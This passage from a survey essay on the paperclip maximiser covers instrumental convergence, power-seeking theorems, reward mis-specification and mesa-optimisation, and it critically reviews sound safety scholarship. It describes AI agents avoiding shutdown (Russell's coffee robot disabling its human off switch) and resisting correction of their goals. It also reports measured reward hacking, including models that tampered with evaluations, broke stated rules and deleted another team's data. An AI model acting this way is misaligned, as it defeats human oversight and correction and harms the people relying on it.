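4. Something can still lower it, namely a change to its code that stops it from using the box.
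5. So its remaining choices all serve to keep its code intact.

Ring and Orseau concluded that under reasonable circumstances this agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Suppose its designers wanted paperclips and gave it one point for each clip that a counter registered, up to 100 a day. Once the agent rigs the counter to read 100 every day, it can raise its total only by running for more days. It then acts as if it had a survival motive, though nobody gave it one.

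Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would leave the box alone, because its utility depends on how many clips exist, and rigging a counter adds none. Whether an agent ends up caring about clips or only about its own survival therefore depends on whether its utility function refers to the world or to its inputs. Ring and Orseau also considered a knowledge-seeking agent and found that it doesn't use the box to deceive itself, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

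### Fetching the coffee

The best-known dispute over survival as a means took place in 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads creatures to dominate others. They thought that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance, two traits that happen to go together in humans.

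Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied in an online discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He had already told a magazine that a robot with the goal of fetching coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In the discussion he described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation and stressed that nobody had put in any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

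If the human would switch the robot off one time in a hundred, leaving the human alone gives a 99% chance of coffee and pressing the button gives 100%. Zador objected that killing humans is risky because others will retaliate. In the toy problem, this adds a risk to pressing the button. If other people then have a 5% chance of stopping the robot, pressing gives only a 95% chance of coffee, and the robot should leave the human alone. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and he was right. But Zador was asking whether the real world resembles that problem, and a proof about the toy problem cannot settle that. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. This did not reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things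 he wanted to avoid.

LeCun's first reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. This fits the calculation above, in which a short task gives little or no reason for self-protection. Russell's claim that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself was therefore too strong. But LeCun's reply doesn't cover a goal with no end, and even a task that looks finished may leave something to do. Bostrom had given the example of a machine whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for its time, it will keep checking, and it has to stay switched on to do that.

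LeCun also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and cited the orangutan as a non-social animal that shows no domination behaviour. This may be true of animals, but for a maximiser, the strength of an instrumental goal is the difference it makes to expected utility. That difference was 224 clips in the ten-day case and negative in the one-day case, and it can be very large if the stakes are large.

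His other main reply was that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. With this reply he accepted Russell's toy problem and shifted the argument to what objectives designers would write. The appeal to evolution was by then no longer part of the dispute, since Russell never claimed that machines inherit a survival instinct. Dan Bruiger, a later critic, claims instead that the argument is missing a step between having a goal and protecting oneself in order to achieve it.

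### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers tried to replace examples such as the coffee robot with general proofs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe made of separate regions. An agent moves resources among the regions, and its total utility is the sum of the utility it gets from each one. They call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. They proved that an agent indifferent to what happens in a region loses no utility by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

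If humans are in the region and paperclips are elsewhere, this is a mathematical form of Yudkowsky's point about people's atoms. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the human region. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the model takes the weight on that region as given, and that designers might be expected to set it high. The agent would then move resources into the human region from everywhere else.

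The most influential result is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021. They studied what optimal agents tend to do when nobody knows their goals. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones, and an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

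They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave gets that state's reward for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose the better of two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

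The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, and a small example shows what "most" means. Suppose a very patient machine can either accept shutdown or stay on and then settle in room A or room B, and only its final state matters. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, staying on is optimal in nine-tenths of the assignments. Turner and his co-authors proved that something similar holds quite generally. If one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

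Shutdown is usually a state the agent cannot leave, so under most reward functions a very patient agent does best by avoiding it. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If one keeps the maze and ghosts but drops the usual score, most ways of rewarding the game's situations still make it best to stay alive, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes while a dead one is stuck on a single screen.

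These results require a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and options with the right symmetry. They also require the agent's policy to be optimal, although real learned policies rarely are, and they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

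### Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney on the limits

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) begins by splitting Bostrom's convergence thesis into a claim about what is useful to *have* and a claim about what is rational to *pursue*. A great deal of money or technology may be useful whatever one wants, but this doesn't make it rational to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time more. A superintelligence that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to improve its mind or hoard resources.

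He then supposes that its desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably choose. He finds no better than even odds that it would choose its own survival, better technology or more resources. He does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

This conflicts less with the theorem about shutdown than it seems to, because the machine became likelier to stay on only when staying on left it a further choice. Without room B, the machine must choose between shutdown and room A. Two different rewards can be assigned to these options in two ways, and each option gets the higher reward in one of them, so the odds are even. Surviving often does bring later choices, but when it would leave the machine nothing to decide, Gallow's bias does not favour survival.

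A random draw is also a strange model of the paperclip machine, because it makes a preference for worlds in which the machine is off just as probable as a preference for worlds full of clips. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the important question is which goals future systems will actually have, and that this is an objection to Gallow's negative results as well as to the thesis he criticises. Gallow accepts that this is the place to object. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, discussing a draft of the paper, he said that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of and asked his critics which one they would use instead. A distribution is useful when a machine's goals are unknown, but the paperclip maximiser's utility function is known, so one can do the calculation directly, as in the ten-day case.

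In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the latest version of his critique, Thorstad (2026) adds that the argument for catastrophe depends on the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown therefore doesn't show that it would take over the world to do so.

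He also offers a counterexample to the way the theorem counts options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the machine does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the machine could do outside, and the theorem implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as staying out. That would give designers an easy way to make machines safe. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, one can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

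This is a good objection to counting states, but the paperclip maximiser would still be dangerous. Dreamland contains no new paperclips, so a maximiser would stay out of it however many states it offered. Thorstad makes a related point when he says that rearranging rewards tells us little about how a given agent will behave, because the agent acts on its own values. His bank robbery example doesn't transfer to the maximiser either, because he has other values that hold him back and Bostrom stipulated that the machine has none. The criticism applies mainly to forecasts about real systems, which may have many values.

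Sharadin (2024) raises a more general difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments for convergence depend on the claim that survival or resources would promote an agent's goals, so they require an account of what it means to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that accepting either kind weakens the case for the frightening conclusions.

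In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He represents an agent's position as the set of gambles over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. On his definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same gambles and some extra ones. Death leaves an agent with a single gamble, which is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get that same gamble by doing nothing, then survival offers that gamble and usually others. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose survival, and may accept some risk or sacrifice to survive.

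Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with three perfect outcomes (utility 1) and one worthless one (utility 0), has an expected utility of 1 in X, where it can rule out the worthless outcome, and 5/6 in Y. An agent that is hard to please, with one perfect outcome and three worthless ones, has an expected utility of 1/3 in X and 1/2 in Y. The first agent would prefer X and the second Y, so nobody can say which kind of power an agent would want without knowing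 something about its utility function.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. How much the convergence thesis predicts therefore depends on what an agent could hope to achieve. In Bostrom's 2003 scenario, the first superintelligence might have no rivals. It would then have a strong reason to take control, unless its prospects were already excellent or taking control required sacrificing a great deal. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little about an agent's behaviour in a world of many machines and institutions of comparable strength, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might want.

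## The objection that the utility function was written wrongly, 2008 to 2026

LeCun blames the paperclip disaster on bad design, remarking that only unbelievably stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective. Some critics treat the disaster as a programming error and recommend writing the utility function more carefully. Others think the machine would correct the error itself, since anything clever enough to take over the world would know what its makers meant. Still others doubt that any function could capture what people value, and conclude that the example discredits utility maximisation but shows nothing about intelligence. The first and third views are inconsistent, because writing the function more carefully helps only if there is a correct function to write.

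### King Midas and the million paperclips

Stuart Russell, whose coffee robot LeCun was discussing, agrees that the objective is at fault. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares the designers of such machines to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. Midas got exactly that, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, retell the story and call the wish an incomplete representation of what Midas wanted. He did want gold, but his wish left out that he also wanted to keep eating, presumably because people don't normally have to say so.

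Russell and these critics agree about the cause of the disaster but disagree about how reassuring that cause is. An ordinary programming error shows up when the program runs, and somebody fixes it, but a maximiser with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent the fix, as Bostrom argued in 2003. The more capable the maximiser is, the more harm it can do with that goal. The goal would therefore have to be written correctly before the machine became powerful.

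If Midas had exempted food and drink from his wish, he would still have needed to exempt his family. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how such repairs can fail. It describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that resets time repeatedly until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is inside a burning building specifies that she should be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative value. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. The button was meant to rule out outcomes the user would regret, but the function penalises only pressing it, so a future in which the user dies too quickly to press it still scores well.

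Another repair is to ask for exactly one million paperclips instead of "as many as possible". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives the same reply as he gave for the machine whose goal was exactly 32. The machine is never completely certain of its count, so it keeps checking and has a reason to build better instruments and more computers to do so. If the goal is *at least* a million, it also has a reason to keep making paperclips, in case some of the first million don't qualify.

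Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million clips and 0 otherwise. After the first count, it is 99.9% sure that there are exactly a million. Each recount, with any repairs that follow, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so its expected utility rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 to 0.99999 but never reaches 1. Since recounting doesn't lower its utility, the machine never stops recounting.

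A penalty for effort would change the result. Suppose each recount lowers utility by 0.00001. The first recount gains 0.0009 and the second gains 0.00009, so both are worth making. The third would gain only 0.000009, so the machine stops. This solves the toy problem, but the designers must then define effort. If the penalty covers only the machine's own electricity use, the machine can get higher utility by having people build and run the counting equipment.

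Bostrom also considers a machine that accepts any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. Such a machine could stop after one count, but its rule also allows it to cover a continent with counting equipment, since that plan has at least a 95% chance of success too. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference entry on machines built for limited jobs, proposes tasks that a machine can complete with bounded effort and resources. This is stricter than limiting the number of clips. Homeostatic objectives, which penalise excess as well as shortage, are a related proposal. Bostrom's reply shows that limiting the number of clips isn't enough, but it doesn't show that every limit would fail, and LeCun could fairly say that engineers should look for one that works.

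### Would the machine know what its makers meant?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness, partly from people's faces, and try to bring it about. In a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with such a recogniser as its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because a network trained on photographs might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. Hibbard had already answered an earlier draft. According to *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), he objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

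The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same complaint about the paperclip example in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and extended it to the designers. He argued that the example requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

Loosemore had turned the complaint into an argument. He takes his title from a scenario in which a machine meant to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, despite its programmers' protests. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

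1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract terms may not pick out anything clear in the world, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. In the scenario, it nevertheless treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
3. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate a contradiction this blatant.
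4. So a machine built this way would notice the fault and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

Loosemore thinks people believe in such machines because they imagine artificial intelligence as a logic engine with explicit goal statements and a utility calculation on top. He contrasts this with systems in which many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints, so that no single goal statement can make the whole system fail. By his count, about seven billion people are working general intelligences of this second kind, and there are none of the logical kind.

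The writer Rob Bensinger had made the best-known reply in 2013, in answer to earlier versions of the argument. A superintelligence would know what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did, but this knowledge need not make it adopt their intention. If the engineers told the paperclip machine that they only wanted enough clips for the office and that its design was a mistake, it could agree and still carry on, because stopping would not lead to more clips. Similarly, people who use contraception may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but this gives them no reason to want more children.

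The second step of Loosemore's argument doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, because the machine didn't reach its goal by fallible reasoning. It can doubt all its conclusions and still want clips. His argument is stronger against the dopamine drip. A machine whose goal is human happiness has to work out what "happiness" refers to. It could get this wrong and find out from the programmers' protests. Better understanding improves its behaviour if the goal is happiness as the machine comes to understand it. But if the goal is whatever a certain trained network classifies as happiness, the machine may understand that the network is a poor guide and still act to satisfy it.

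The designers could instead tell the machine to make paperclips in the way they mean. Loosemore notes that Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea for a machine to check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky worried, though, that a machine with the goal of satisfying them might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. If the check is one more source of utility, the machine can trade it against other sources or obtain approval by force. If the check is a strict condition on every action, the machine cannot skip it for the sake of efficiency. The designers would still have to define what counts as an action and as an honest answer.

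Bensinger argued that an intelligent machine may know what people meant, but someone has to build it to act on that knowledge, and has to do so before it is too powerful to correct. His argument leaves open how hard such a machine would be to build. Language models now follow many ordinary requests as people intend them, without anyone having defined the words in code, which counts against the older picture of a machine that takes every instruction disastrously literally. Developers also test these models before release, which answers part of Pinker's complaint about designers. Researchers can measure whether the models still do what people meant when a shortcut would score better.

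### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) gives the critics a stronger argument because it starts from a premise that Bostrom accepts. Bostrom had written that nobody could code a goal such as happiness by hand, since the definition would have to end in terms such as mathematical operators and memory addresses. Petersen points out that paperclips are not much easier to define. A definition would have to specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, and clips in a computer simulation. It would also have to specify whether clips still count if they can never hold paper, because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might want to clip it, into more clips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

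Yudkowsky's formula for the machine's utility adds up the seconds each paperclip exists, but it seems exact only because it leaves "paperclip" undefined. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it would not help much, because everything resembles the sample in some way, perhaps even in having similar dust on its surface.

Petersen infers that a machine with a complex goal would have to learn it. The machine can easily learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by trying it and stopping if it doesn't lead to more clips. It can't test a final goal this way, because a final goal serves no further goal. This creates a dilemma that Petersen names after Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

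Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard. The machine would adjust its beliefs and its various descriptions of the goal until they fit together, and any of them could be revised. For example, if its description of a paperclip both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, it has to change that description. Humans seem to do this when they work out what they really want, as when Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money. Petersen thinks that ethics can influence a machine that reasons about its final goal in this way, and that an ethical superintelligence is therefore more probable than Bostrom allows. He doesn't claim that coherence is enough by itself. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible, and so adds premises about the beliefs any superintelligence would have.

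The argument works less well against a machine that pursues a crude substitute for what people mean by "paperclip" than against one that pursues the real meaning. Designers could write a template, say a piece of steel wire of a certain length with three bends at certain angles, and have the machine count whatever matches it. The template is definite enough to maximise, and turning the Earth into objects that match it would be just as bad as turning it into real paperclips.

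A machine that does learn its goal also needs a rule for what counts as evidence about it. Petersen discusses a design in which the machine considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability of being the right one, and acts on the average. Suppose it is 99% sure that only useful clips count and gives 1% to the view that all clips count. It can make 10 million useful clips and leave the Earth alone, which is worth 10 million on either view. Or it can convert the Earth into a million billion useless ones:

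0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,000,000

On average the conversion is worth a million times as much, so the machine converts the Earth even though it assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the conversion being worthless. The designers could prevent this by putting the two views on a common scale, but they would have to choose the right scale. Petersen himself says that the design mostly moves the problem to the rule that decides which utility function is correct, which nobody knows how to specify.

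### Can any function capture what people value?

Hibbard later shared much of Yudkowsky's worry. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he imagines a company, Omniscience, whose central computer understands society far better than any human. The chief executive, unable to follow its reasoning, tells it to maximise profits. Most people given this instruction would balance it against norms such as not killing. The machine would consider the legal penalties for killing, but if it could avoid them, it would have no other reason not to kill. Hibbard thinks that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that machines should learn those values statistically.

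Hibbard nevertheless defends utility functions against the more radical critics. He points out that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if they rank any two outcomes, with ties allowed, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. If human preferences meet both conditions, a correct utility function exists even if nobody can write it down.

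People may not have complete preferences. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may be unable to rank them. A small rise in the lawyer's salary would settle the matter if the two were tied, but here it may not. People also disagree with one another. Hibbard replies that incomplete preferences don't support choosing a most preferred outcome. This is true, but it could also be a reason to build machines that don't always look for a most preferred outcome.

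Even if the radical critics are right, their argument amounts to advice about design, most of which Russell could accept. The paperclip machine would still be possible, because its utility function has to cover only clips, not human values, and is easy to state once someone has defined a clip. A further question is how much harm an incomplete function would do. One might hope that a function containing most of what people care about would lead to most of what they want.

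Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this hope can fail badly. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, and the human's utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. The human gives the robot a proxy utility function that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

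If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This is not always terrible for the human, and the main theorem gives a condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states that give the human at least that much form a compact set. Here this means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually drives the human's utility to that level or below it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses. Conversely, if the condition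 fails, there is some proxy that a robot could pursue to the limit without this result.

Suppose 100 units of resources are divided between paperclips, which get *p* units, and everything else humans need, which gets *h* units. True utility is ln *p* + ln *h*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either matters less the more of it there is. The proxy counts only *p*.

| Paperclips (*p*) | Everything else (*h*) | True utility |
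|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

As *h* approaches zero, utility falls without limit. If the machine starts with 10 units in paperclips, its first 40 extra units make people better off, so the objective would look good in an early test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. The site's objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

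The result depends on the form of the utility function and on *h* being free to fall. If true utility were simply *p* + *h*, every split would be worth 100 and leaving out *h* would do no harm. If something outside the machine's control kept *h* at 30 or more, utility would fall no lower than 7.65 as the machine moved past the even split. The result also concerns leaving a term out entirely, which can be much worse than giving it the wrong weight. A proxy of ln *p* + 0.1 ln *h* gives human needs a tenth of their proper weight, and a machine that maximises it leaves about 9 units for *h*, for a true utility of 6.72.

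The theorem doesn't refute utility maximisation, because its model assumes that the human has a true utility function and that a robot maximising it would do as well as possible. The theorem is about a robot that is given a fixed, incomplete function and left to run. It counts against the advice to write the function more carefully if the writer is bound to forget something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that writers are bound to do so, and that mis-specified rewards are a fundamental problem, not just poor engineering. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts can't cover everything. A factory manager's contract doesn't need to forbid poisoning the river, because the manager already considers the consequences of doing what the community regards as wrong. According to the paper, machines will need some technical equivalent of this.

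Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up help. A robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged can raise the proxy safely, though it is hard to build a machine that avoids affecting things nobody has listed. The human can also revise the proxy as the world changes. In the small case, the human would ask for more paperclips while *p* was below 50 and then switch the machine off. The proof assumes that the robot neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than the human can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human from changing its objective. This is a serious condition because, by Bostrom's 2003 argument, a maximiser has a reason to prevent such changes.

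### How often agents cheat

Recent language models allow a partial test of these arguments, because people give them tasks in ordinary words and often score the results with automatic checks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a measure of reward hacking, which it defines as agents cheating to complete ordinary tasks, and gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs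 from 1.2% to 7.8%.

In one run that Faisal describes, an agent told to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using. This resembles the case of *p* and *h*, since the task mentioned free space and the agent sacrificed something that the task presumably didn't mention. But different models given the same wording cheated at very different rates, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation. Much of the difference must come from how developers trained the models. Gray Swan's figures can't show whether the training objectives were mis-specified or whether training produced goals that nobody specified.

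Better specification reduces cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to close loopholes in the test environment cut the cheating rate by 87.7% without reducing task success. The drop was 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find. A low rate may therefore partly reflect easy tasks.

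Stating the rules doesn't always stop a model from breaking them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gave four models a sorting task that was sometimes impossible, and found that they often tampered with the evaluation even when the prompt forbade it. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

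These results fit Bensinger's distinction, some better than others, since a model can evidently state a rule correctly and then break it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, the clearest case of knowing a rule without complying. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. That looks more like a bad interpretation, and Loosemore could say that a better reasoner would have recognised the mistake.

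None of this shows that the models are maximisers. An agent that cheats to pass a test may stop once it has passed, and Gray Swan's scenarios don't measure whether it would go on to gather resources or resist correction. The rates also depend on what the agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. Agents then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. A rate measured on single agents could therefore be much too low for agents that work in teams. The paperclip maximiser is simpler because its utility function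 stays the same whatever other machines do.

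## The example reread as a goal that training produced, 2019 to 2025

The dispute over the utility function assumes that somebody wrote one. Developers of modern AI systems write a training objective, but not the finished system's goals, if it has any. On a second reading of the paperclip example, the designers asked for something sensible, but training produced a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky says he meant this from the start.

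### The squiggle maximiser

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people took the example to be about a machine whose owners told it to make paperclips. He thought the lesson they drew from that version was false. The machine he had in mind ended up with a goal that nobody chose, and it made tiny molecular shapes that happened to look like paperclips.

By April 2023 LessWrong had renamed its entry on the example "Squiggle Maximizer". The revision history, which lists editors but not dates, shows that Raymond Arnold changed "paperclips" in the definition to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". He also added a historical note and deleted a sentence about a machine of roughly human intelligence that might earn money to buy paperclips, presumably because molecular squiggles are not sold. The first version of the note stated as fact that the originally intended lesson was a failure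 of inner alignment. A later edit changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was. The later wording is more careful because it attributes the claim to Yudkowsky, who made it some two decades after 2003, the year it concerns.

The 2003 texts don't settle the matter. In his message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky adds that devotion to paperclips strikes us as stupid only because of our full moral outlook, but he doesn't explain how a mind would come to be like that. Nobody in the message orders any paperclips, so it fits his later explanation, but it would fit a machine with a foolishly programmed goal equally well. The message also doesn't mention molecules. The designers' mistake in Bostrom's paper sounds more like a badly chosen objective than training gone wrong.

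In his reference entry on the example, the one that counts clip-seconds, Yudkowsky rejects the story of an AI in a paperclip factory. He suggests instead a research system that failed to preserve the utility function its makers intended, or one with a poorly specified rule for learning values. A poorly specified rule is a specification error, so even his preferred version only partly fits the second reading.

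The factory setting was missing in 2003. Bostrom added it himself in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. Readers who took the example to be about a bad instruction were therefore following him. Since Yudkowsky's complaint, Bostrom doesn't seem to have said publicly which reading he prefers.

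Some LessWrong users objected to the new name. One argued that a literal paperclip maximiser and a squiggle maximiser are different ideas, related only by etymology. Another thought the paperclip story was still better for newcomers, and had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips.

There is at least an argument for the squiggles being small. Suppose a goal gives one point for every object of a certain shape, with no minimum size. A kilogram of steel makes a thousand one-gram paperclips, but if a clip weighing a billionth of a gram also counts, the same kilogram makes a trillion. Yudkowsky has since said that the small size is only a natural guess, and that what matters is that the objects would be worthless. Asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly want tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four and admitted he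 had not considered the question before. So he uses the squiggle maximiser as a simple example of a worthless goal, and thinks most uncontrolled superintelligences would want something else.

### Red doors

This reading takes its vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the search for a way to do that was carried out by its designer. Image classifiers are generally not optimisers either, since training has shaped them to make few errors but they don't search for ways to make fewer.

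Other networks might be optimisers, and then there are two objectives to keep apart.

1. Developers choose a training objective and an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to raise its score.
2. The algorithm scores what the network does. It doesn't directly select what the network is aiming at.
3. On some tasks planning works better than fixed habits, so training may produce a network that plans, with an objective of its own.
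4. This objective has to lead to high scores in the situations that come up in training. It need not agree with the training objective anywhere else.
5. Once training is over, the training objective has no further effect on what the network does. The network acts on its own objective.

Hubinger and his co-authors call the training objective the base objective and the network's own one the mesa-objective. If the network plans perfectly, they write the relationship roughly as

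θ\* = argmax over θ of E[*O*_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

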